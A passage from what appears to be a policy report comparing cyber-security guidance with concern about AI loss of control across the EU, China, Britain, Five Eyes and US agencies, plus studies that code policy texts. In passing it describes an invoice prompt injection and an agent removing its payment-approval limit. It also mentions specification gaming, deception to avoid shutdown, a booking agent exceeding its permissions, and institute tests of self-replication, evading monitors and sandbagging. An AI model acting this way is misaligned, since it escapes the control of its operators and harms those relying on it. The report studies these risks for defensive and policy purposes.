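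The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives loss of control far more weight. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories it covers must assess the risks of loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

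A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. These duties resemble the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, except that signatories must address loss of control.

The EU chapter also covers cyber security at length, and it treats some loss of control risks as security problems. Its passage on insider threats includes models that copy out their own weights or sabotage the company's work. It also puts a model copying its own weights in the same category of reportable security breach as a cyber attack. This is an example of what Snow and colleagues called frame bridging.

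China's AI Safety Governance Framework also gave loss of control more weight in its second version. The first version, published by TC260 in September 2024, listed loss of control last among its ethical risks and warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Its measures against ethical risks were much more modest, such as screening training data for discrimination and having emergency controls for AI in critical sectors. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and gave more attention to human intervention. Neither version is binding, and both also cover misuse, data security and attacks on models.

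### Limiting an agent's permissions

Cyber agencies and people worried about AI catastrophe both recommend limiting what an AI agent may do. For example, a company might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments. A manager must approve any payment above £5,000, and the accounting system stores that rule in a settings file.

DSIT's provision 2.6 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and to assess the risk of granting them. For example, an agent that pays suppliers might have a limit in its settings file that sends payments of £5,000 or more to a manager for approval. An attacker could send an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to remove the limit and pay £200,000 into a new account. Paying suppliers does not require editing the settings file, so the agent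 should not have that permission. The attacker might still get a payment of less than £5,000, but the £200,000 payment would have to go to the manager.

Now suppose there is no attacker. The manager has told the agent to clear every invoice by the end of the month and has gone on holiday. Approvals are delaying the work, so the agent tries to remove the rule requiring them, but it again lacks the permission to do so. People worried about loss of control have this kind of case in mind. Bengio and colleagues include an AI system's permissions among the conditions that determine whether it has the opportunity to undermine human control. The EU drafters wanted companies to sandbox models partly to stop them from copying themselves out.

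The instruction is the same in both cases, but the follow-up work depends on the reason for it. A company that fears only the invoice fraud can set the permission correctly and then concentrate on how the attacker could get in. If the agent itself may be the problem, the company also has to find out whether the agent could get around the limit, for example by exploiting a flaw in the accounting software or persuading a junior employee to change the file. Someone has to test the agent by giving it a reason to try, and the company has to store the logs where the agent cannot edit them.

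The reasons for limiting permissions also affect how strict the limits should be. DSIT let operators choose controls after weighing the cost and their own tolerance for risk. That is sensible when the company bears the loss, as with a fraudulent payment. But a company that trains a very capable model may impose much of the risk on people outside it, so its own tolerance is a poor guide. The EU code asked signatories to judge possible harm to society as a whole, so two companies could follow the same advice on permissions and set very different limits.

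### Guidance on AI agents in 2026

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the cyber agencies of its "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance deals with attacks on agents and also explicitly covers harm from the AI system itself, or "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour".

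The agencies described an agent that must keep a server running for as long as possible, and so disables security updates to avoid restarts. Engineers call this specification gaming, because the agent satisfies the wording of its goal and defeats its purpose. They also wrote that some AI systems had shown a capacity for "strategic deception", and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Ministers in Seoul had raised evasion and deception two years earlier. The agencies now attached instructions to the problem:

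- people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval;
- agents may not change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions;
- a person reviews any request to delete logs;
- monitors compare an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour, and its current goals with the approved ones;
- operators regularly test whether the agent can get past its safeguards, including human reviewers.

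Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly. With these steps in place, limiting an agent's permissions serves both purposes from the payments example.

The 2026 text still focuses mainly on attackers. Of its five scenarios, three involve harm caused by malicious people, one combines a design flaw with a bad outside tool, and one describes an error that nobody can trace. No agent deliberately works against its operators in any of the scenarios. Even in the one for "behaviour risks", a malicious employee tells an agent to delete firewall logs. Under the heading "Rogue agents", the agencies discussed agents that attackers had compromised. They also insisted that AI security belongs within existing cyber security frameworks.

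In its own advice on agents, the NCSC told organisations to make sure that their incident plans covered "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It also told them to start small and "apply existing cyber hygiene". An incident plan assumes that the organisation can recover, so the loss of control in this advice is milder than the kind Bengio and colleagues define, in which there is no clear way back.

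In August, ASD (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. For the gym this was an intrusion, although nobody had intended one. ASD treated the incident as a case of goal misalignment and specification gaming. It told users to keep a person involved in reviewing an agent's actions, and told companies with online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

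Nine days later the NCSC issued interim advice in response to several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency recommended sandboxes, human oversight and tight limits on access. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that the agency urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down. The NCSC was still writing formal guidance to replace the advice.

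ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, told its members that the NCSC's post followed an incident report by the AI Security Institute. The institute had found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in its test case, and thought similar cases could become more common. This sequence is some evidence that the two communities reinforce each other, since the institute's research covers human control and a cyber agency addressed the same problem soon afterwards with familiar security measures.

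American agencies went furthest on 16 October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or security measures, including those meant to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The definition therefore excludes actions directed by attackers, who were present in almost every case in the 2023 guidelines.

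The agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages. They advise organisations to prepare technical controls and staff; detect unexpected activity and check that their monitors work; respond by preserving evidence and shutting the activity down; verify containment before restarting the agent; and report to affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance is mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed cyber security guidance on sandboxes for model tests.

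The title overstates how far the agencies had moved towards the catastrophic-risk framing. They define a "super intelligence agent" as a system that can interact with an environment and act autonomously towards a goal, which fits the ordinary AI agents of 2026. The words "super intelligence" match the name of the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump had announced twelve days earlier. A control incident may also be brief and harmless, since the definition does not require control to be hard to regain. The agencies based the practices on NIST's existing cyber security framework and named its individual controls throughout.

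Press language adds to the confusion. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, used "rogue" for agents that act without instructions, whereas the Five Eyes agencies had used it in May for agents under an attacker's influence. Someone searching for "rogue agents" would find both uses and might count them as the same concern.

The agencies also continued their work on attackers. On 30 November CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that let intruders use AI agents to attack more organisations faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA said the tools changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods or vulnerabilities involved. The FBI promoted its own six-step defence plan the next day. The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on the same subject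 that month. In about four months, the same British and American agencies had issued advice on agents that misbehave and on people who use agents to attack.

The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Cyber hygiene | Misuse | Loss of control | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA, November 2023 | Main subject | Controls against malicious use | Absent, though one passage covers unexpected behaviour | A sentence on AI's benefits |
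| NSA, April 2024 | Main subject | Attackers who take over AI systems | One phrase on risks "from" the system | Absent |
| NIST profile, July 2024 | One of 12 risks | Weapons, cyber attacks, abusive content | Absent, with speculative risks excluded | Not a subject |
| DSIT, January 2025 | Main subject | Recommends telling users which uses are prohibited | Absent, though oversight and permissions would help | In the announcement |
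| EU code, July 2025 | Detailed, for the strongest models | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation | One of four risks every signatory must assess | Not a subject |
| China's framework, 2024 and 2025 | Data, models and supply chains | Crime, weapons, disinformation | Last of the ethical risks, then a principle | Encourages innovation |
| ASD, May 2026 | Main subject | Attackers who take over agents | Deception and avoiding shutdown, without the term | A few phrases on automation |
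| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | The basis of the ten practices | Outside the definition of an incident | "Control incidents", mild or severe | Not a subject |

### Neglect or mandate

The documents of 2023 to 2025 can be read as showing either that the cyber agencies neglected loss of control or that they kept to the job governments had given them.

The agencies' descriptions of themselves favour the second reading. NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe the agency as Britain's technical authority on cyber security, and as neither a policy department nor a regulator. The American and allied agencies ended their April 2024 advice by tying it to their "cybersecurity missions". Britain had also launched the AI Safety Institute in the same month as the guidelines, so a cyber agency that declared safety tests out of scope could reasonably expect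 the institute to do them. In its announcement, NCSC presented the guidelines as building on the legacy of the AI Safety Summit.

The agencies' mandate cannot fully explain this, though. It stayed broadly the same between 2023 and 2026, yet by 2026 the same agencies were writing about AI systems that deceive and avoid shutdown, while still describing AI security as part of cyber security. Their mandate would have allowed them to write about these risks earlier. Only a month after the April 2024 advice, ministers in Seoul described models that evade human oversight, so governments already considered the danger serious.

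The agencies' readers had changed in the meantime. In 2023 most organisations were adopting chatbots and prediction tools that could do little by themselves. Advice on agents that edit their own permissions is almost useless to a company whose chatbot only answers questions. By 2026 organisations were giving agents access to payments and customer records, and the agencies could point to real incidents. The earlier lack of such advice probably did little harm to ordinary businesses, especially as the agencies already recommended sandboxes, restricted actions and monitoring.

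The charge of neglect is stronger for guidance aimed at companies that train the most advanced models. These companies had reason to worry about deceptive behaviour well before their customers did, because researchers were already seeing simple forms of it in tests. The EU drafters covered these companies in July 2025, but American agencies did not address uninstructed actions during training in comparable detail until October 2026.

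On either reading, neither subject crowded out the other. The early cyber documents did not cover loss of control, and the later ones added a passage on it without dropping advice on attackers. Coverage of both subjects grew, which fits one reinforcing the other, but more capable agents could also have caused that growth. The form of the newer advice is better evidence of reinforcement, because the agencies could adapt their existing access limits, logs and incident plans to systems that misbehave without an attacker.

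### How Britain merged AI with cyber security

Lilly Muller's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (2025), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, traces the mandate to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which some British officials called a "Sputnik moment". Machine learning had helped to defend networks for years without attracting much political interest. ChatGPT gave policymakers a picture of what AI could become, and they scrambled to fit it into existing security frameworks. In Muller's account, this led to a new policy direction that made AI and cyber security together central to national security.

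Muller thinks companies shaped this direction. British policymakers dealt closely with Silicon Valley and relied on industry's account of the technology. This could favour companies' visions of the future over democratic oversight and narrow the debate about what AI is for. Muller regards the 2023 guidelines as pragmatic, and asks more generally who benefits when governments describe AI as changing everything in security.

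The list of contributors gives some support to the view that companies influenced the guidelines. Of the 17 organisations that the agencies thanked, 11 were companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI. The rest were universities and research institutes, and none was a civil liberties group or trade union. But company influence does not easily explain why the guidelines left out loss of control, because the heads of three of those companies had publicly warned of extinction from AI.

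Muller's article also offers thin evidence for its claim about how policy changed. It is a short essay that cites events such as the Bletchley summit as steps towards merging AI with cyber security, but the summit's declaration mentions cyber security only once, as a field that frontier AI might endanger. DSIT's description of AI security as a subset of cyber security, published four weeks before the essay, is a clearer example of the merger.

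Muller also describes confusion over the meaning of AI in British policy. Some people prioritise AI safety, which the essay explains as guarding against misuse, and others prioritise AI security, which it explains as defending systems against new threats. Neither category covers a system that causes harm without an attacker or a malicious user. If officials divided the subject this way, both groups could do their work properly and still leave out loss of control.

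## Studies that code or count large sets of documents

A few dozen well-known speeches, declarations and guidance documents may not be typical of what governments write about AI. Several research teams have sorted or counted larger collections, mostly of American texts.

### Scoring a thousand documents

The main collection is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. It holds laws, bills, executive orders, standards and agency documents that deal directly with AI, and usually leaves out general laws that affect AI. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues complained that people who study such texts lacked shared concepts for describing them.

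*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reports a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET in which a language model scored more than 950 AGORA documents against a list of risks. To choose the model, the team compared how six human reviewers and five language models classified the same six documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. The MIT AI Risk Repository published an update under the same title in April 2026, covering more than 1,000 documents.

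For each of 24 risks, the model scores a document 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most with no specific measures, and 3 if it sets out clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. For example, a bill with one sentence about tampering with military AI would score 2 for attacks on AI systems. It would score 3 if it also specified who must test the systems, how often, and what follows a failed test.

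### Attacks on AI systems and AI with its own goals

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of the five most covered risks starts with attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses that make them possible. The other four are governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered risks include the welfare of AI systems and environmental harm. The category closest to active loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is on neither list.

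*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all 24 risks in part of the collection. It covers 684 US federal documents that Congress or the government last acted on between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
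| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |

In the study by Hung and colleagues, nearly nine times as many documents mention attacks on AI systems as mention AI pursuing its own goals. AI pursuing its own goals ties with toxic content and environmental harm for seventeenth place, just above the bottom five categories. The study prints the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories under each other's names, so those two rows may be swapped, but this does not affect the comparison above.

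Some writing about loss of control falls under other headings. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, and "loss of human agency" includes people handing key decisions to AI, which is passive loss of control. These two headings and the one for loss of control itself total 225 documents, or fewer if some documents appear under more than one, compared with 332 on attacks.

When drafters do raise AI with its own goals, they treat it about as thoroughly as attacks. Roughly 26% of the documents that mention it include detailed measures, compared with 22% for attacks, a difference of about two documents.

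The nine-to-one ratio does not show that one subject displaced the other, because a document can mention both, and mentions, unlike shares of a text, do not have to add up to a fixed total. A better test would be to count how many of the 38 documents also mention attacks. If the two subjects were unrelated, about 18 would, because about half of all the documents do. A much lower number would suggest crowding out, and a much higher one would fit reinforcement, although long documents that mention everything would also produce a high number. Hung and colleagues paired risks with economic sectors rather than with one another, so their figures do not settle the question. They also pooled six years of documents, and more than three of those years came before the 2023 extinction statement.

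They suggest a simpler cause for the ranking. Risks that match an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security, tend to get more mentions and more practical detail than risks that don't. Hilgartner and Bosk made a similar point about social problems in general. On this account, loss of control would have had few mentions even if nobody had written about cyber security.

### How far to trust the scores

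Human reviewers checked only six documents, which provides little evidence of how well the model identifies rare risks. About one federal document in 18 mentions AI pursuing its own goals. If the reviewers had picked their six at random from the federal set, the chance that none mentioned it would have been roughly 70%. The comparison would then not have tested whether the model recognises the subject. The team may have chosen the documents for variety, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has been working on a fuller validation study.

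The model also tends to score documents too highly when they contain general language about governance. On an earlier page, the *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative team said it could not rely on the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model did not understand that category well enough. Stock phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" might similarly inflate the count for security. The number of documents with detailed measures is probably more reliable, since a phrase alone cannot get the top score. Attacks on AI systems still lead by that count, 73 to 10.

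AGORA enters single sections of America's defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set defence policy, as separate items, so one large act can count many times while a major executive order may count once. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), examined 147 items that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from these defence acts. Security was the most common risk-related concept, and more than half of the items on security dealt with cyber security. ETO attributes this to the number of defence items, so much of the attention to security in federal law may reflect the kind of bill that Congress manages to pass. ETO also found more items that support or study AI than items that address its risks or harms, so promoting AI was a more common theme than either cyber security or loss of control.

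Many of the other documents never took effect. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the April update by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that only 44% of the texts the team classed as binding law are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A failed bill is better evidence of what its sponsors cared about than of what the government did.

The ranking can reverse when a study covers only prominent documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an online essay, rates prominent AI policies in eight categories. "Alignment & Control" has the highest average score, 1.04, against 0.73 for "Security & Conflict". The categories differ from MIT's, so the scores are not directly comparable. The contrast is still plausible, because a few ambitious texts, such as the EU's code for the most advanced models, discuss loss of control at length, while hundreds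 of narrow bills on drones, procurement or research grants do not.

### Securitisation: threats and risks

Securitisation theory deals with what officials want to do about a danger, which counts of mentions leave out. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) takes the theory from the scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In this theory, someone with authority, such as a president, tells an audience that something it values faces a threat to its survival, and that the usual rules must be set aside to protect it. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the danger is real. The thing in need of protection, normally the nation, is called the "referent object".

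Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells separate a threat version of securitisation from a risk version. In the threat version, the speaker names an adversary, calls for urgent action and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. For example, a president might classify AI research overnight because a rival was about to steal it. In the risk version, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm later, often without an enemy, and asks for precautions and steady regulation. Here a president might require wide safety margins in every large model in case something went wrong. In normal politics, officials weigh AI's costs and benefits as they would for any other policy.

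They applied this scheme to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used text-analysis software to label passages with 30 codes, such as "security" and "regulation", and counted how often two codes occurred together. The two researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study.

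| Code | Total uses | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 457 | 7 | 19 | 1 |

"Security" occurs with "threat" in 6.6% of its uses and with "catastrophic" in 2.1%. For "control" the proportions are nearly reversed, at 2.1% and 6.2%. This might reflect the report's two framings, with one vocabulary for adversaries and another for AI systems that escape human control.

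The code "control" is too broad to give a count of passages on loss of control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not define it, and in American AI policy the word can refer to export controls, arms control, government supervision or human control of a machine. The count seems to include some export controls, since "control" occurs with "adversary" 13 times in the table and "regulation" does so only once, and export controls are the obvious kind of control for officials to direct at adversaries. "Control" may also refer to the remedy in many of the 41 passages where it occurs with "catastrophic", as "regulation" presumably does in the 19 where it occurs with "catastrophic".

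The totals also include joint statements by international groups of scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that these statements often used "catastrophic", with an urgency they did not find in domestic government documents, so many of the 41 pairings probably came from the scientists. The researchers also looked for government reports that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a good deal about security.

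### Two American documents compared

Comparing single documents is more informative. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is mostly in the risk version, with "regulation" accounting for 20.32% of its codes and "militarization" for 1.60%. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, has the opposite pattern, with 3.34% for "regulation" and 10.67% for "militarization". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who date that report to 2019, class it as the threat version and count 696 references to China in it.

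They think the institution explains much of this difference, since defence bodies look for adversaries and the White House has to manage the whole economy. The party in power may also matter, because most of the threat-version texts date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk version was more common under Biden. They call that inconclusive, partly because a 2020 order by Trump leaned towards the risk version. Timing is a third possible explanation, since the commission wrote before ChatGPT and the White House wrote five months after the extinction statement.

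It is also hard to tell where the risk version of securitisation ends and ordinary politics begins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the executive order as a form of securitisation, but say that its main demand on developers, to report on training and test results, would be normal in the aviation or pharmaceutical industries. By that standard, much of the cyber agencies' guidance would also be ordinary politics, even though its titles use the word "security".

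### Protecting the nation and protecting humanity

Buzan and Wæver use "macrosecuritisation" for cases where the threat is larger than any one nation. In the AI texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined, the thing to protect is humanity. They classify the 2023 extinction statement as the threat version of macrosecuritisation because it compares AI with nuclear war. This classification seems too strong for a sentence that proposes no measures. The scientists' joint statements are a clearer example. In March 2024 the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and asked for research and international governance, which is the risk version.

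According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, whether protecting the nation helps to protect humanity depends on how officials frame the threat and which measures they choose. If many states share the threat, national action can be a first step toward protecting humanity. For example, a government that fears terrorists with biological weapons may require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of DNA orders, which also makes other countries safer. States gave up their own biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Loss of control is also a shared threat, because a system that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it as well as others.

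If the threat is a rival state, protecting the nation can lead each government to invest in military AI and take fewer precautions, and can make agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to launch a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Vance and later Trump accepted precautions only if America kept its lead over China, a condition under which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect cooperation to fail.

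The rival-state framing can still have good side effects. A government that makes companies protect model weights from China also keeps those weights from terrorists.

The coded texts do not test this part of the article's argument, because they contain no information about what governments later did. The biological weapons case is also a favourable one, since a weapon is easier to abandon than a technology that governments expect to bring both wealth and military power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that the advantage states expect from AI will affect which course those states take, and prefer to move AI risks into ordinary policymaking over time. The cyber agencies have arguably done some of this for loss of control, by turning it into instructions about permissions and logs.

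### Outside the United States

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms:

score = log(observed ÷ expected) ÷ −log(observed)

"Observed" is the share of windows that contain both terms, and "expected" is the share that would contain both by chance. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together. The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.52) and "robustness" in the United States (0.38). In China, where one word covers both safety and security, the closest term was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the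 same vocabulary to regulate different things: certified products in the EU, reliable systems in the United States and social order in China.

The American result is much weaker than it looks. Rare words can score very high on this measure, and "robustness" appears in only 15 American windows. Because the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word appears in exactly 15 windows, so the finding seems to rest on one use of "robustness" close to "safety". "Stability" appears in 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine uses, and "health" appears in 975 in the EU texts, which makes the European result the firmest. Among the more common American terms, "harm" (0.18) is slightly closer to "safety" than "security" is (0.15).

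In each of the three collections, none of the 20 terms nearest to "safety" refers to human control. Drafters in all three places usually used the word to mean something else, which is a further reason not to treat mentions of "safety" as mentions of loss of control.

Governments that do not build frontier AI have different priorities from those that do. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 strategies. Their ratings for safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal.

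The dangers African governments discussed were mostly near-term ones, including disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, lost jobs and cyber security. Iluobe and Selvan found little about concentrated power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, though Morocco went furthest in raising the dangers of advanced AI. They think governments with urgent shortages in health, education and energy put development first, and that near-term risks get more attention than distant ones because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation. Hung and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the American pattern. Iluobe and Selvan do not say that cyber security displaced the subjects that got little attention.

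An emphasis on growth may have kept attention to safety low in general, but it cannot explain why some strategies did better on safety than others, since all of them gave growth the same high rating. Nigeria and Morocco strongly emphasized both development and safety, so a long strategy document can do both.

Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as medium-high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in the country's speeches and statements. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

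## Institutes, remits and budgets

Ministers can change how they describe AI risk without changing the work officials do on it. Teams, budgets and published research are therefore better evidence than speeches of whether concern about cyber attacks has reduced work on loss of control. Britain is the clearest test, because its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said its work would stay the same.

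### Britain's institute and its new name

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million for research on the most capable AI models. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Safety Institute and its successor both use the abbreviation AISI. AISI reported on its blog that it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

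The UK AI Safety Institute's early work covered both cyber security and loss of control. In May 2024 it published tests of leading models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, how well they could act as agents, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed. That August it announced research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. It planned to focus on loss of control and autonomy in models more advanced than any then in existence.

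The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (14 February 2025) set out the institute's new remit. It confirmed the criminal misuse team and defence partnership that Kyle had announced in Munich that day, and his statement that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. It also added the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the NCSC as partners. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, backed Kyle's assurance that its work would not change, and said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

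These assurances were partly true, since the testing for weapons and cyber attacks had begun before the institute was renamed. But the crime team was new, and Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine bias and misinformation. The press release also listed only weapons, cyber attacks and crimes as serious risks, and did not mention loss of control. Anyone who read only the press release would have concluded that the institute was dropping the subject.

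### What the institute worked on next

AISI kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. On 11 March 2025, less than a month later, it wrote that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems, and that the gap between what models could do and the means of limiting them was growing fast. It was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control.

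In May it published AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software. Because such tests can miss what a skilled attacker could get a model to do, cyber experts also worked with the models directly to find the limits of the models' abilities.

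The Autonomous Systems team studied loss of control by asking whether a model could get round the measures that restrain it, and whether it would try. The team broke each dangerous ability into smaller skills and tested them one at a time. It had built 50 tasks to test self-replication. In one, a model had to copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without being noticed by a language model that judged its behaviour. The team was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might also behave well until it saw evidence that the date was after its pre-release tests.

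The teams planned joint work, including a project to test whether an AI system could attack a developer's own computers well enough to steal model weights.

The new criminal misuse team asked models for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. A language model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The early tests covered only single text requests and did not measure whether the help would make a criminal more successful. The team was hiring that July, when UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute had not yet decided what its interventions would be.

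The institute's blog, a rough measure of its output, carried 72 posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026. Judging by titles and summaries, 18 were mainly about loss of control, on questions such as whether models sabotage safety research, escape their test environments or get past monitors. Nine were mainly about cyber attack or defence. Of the 25 posts before the renaming, one was mainly about loss of control and one about cyber attack or defence.

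| Measure | Cyber attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas AISI gives as examples, 2026 | One of seven (cyber misuse) | Three of seven (alignment, control, autonomy) |
| Tests in the May 2025 agenda | More than 80 automated tests | 50 self-replication tasks |
| Blog posts, February 2025 to October 2026 | 9 | 18 |
| Of these, posts in 2025 | 0 | 7 |

In the ten months after it put "security" in its name, the institute published seven posts on loss of control and none mainly about AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks. All nine of its cyber posts date from 2026, when models were improving quickly at hacking.

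Four of the 18 posts on loss of control concern misbehaviour in cyber tests or attacks that nobody had authorised. Counting them as cyber posts instead would leave 14 on loss of control and 13 on cyber. The posts also represent very different amounts of work. The institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Its research on hacking with intelligence partners is probably the most sensitive part, so the true share of cyber work may be higher. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that work on loss of control ended when the institute was renamed.

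### Grants and budgets

The institute's grants show the same emphasis. DSIT launched the first fund under the institute's new name on 5 March 2025, with £5 million for research on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. It justified the fund on grounds of national security, public confidence and growth. In April the institute announced 20 grants for making society more resilient to AI, from a scheme that had offered up to £200,000 each, so they total at most £4 million. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems pursue what people want, is much larger. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects and had £27 million, some of it from outside partners.

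The following month Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, cited the Alignment Project when he told Parliament what the government was doing about loss of control (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that "many experts" took the possibility seriously, which left open whether ministers did.

The institute's core budget is harder to divide because the published totals cover all its teams. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives it £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million it had been receiving. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. Spread over the same four years, this would raise the average to £90 million.

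Healey's package also shows that much of the government's work on cyber attack is done outside the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend networks, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity. The AI security measures include no separate scheme for loss of control, so that work depends on its share of the institute's money.

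The Treasury justified the spending by citing security and growth, saying that the economic benefits of AI would come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Some of the money will still pay for research on loss of control.

### The American institute

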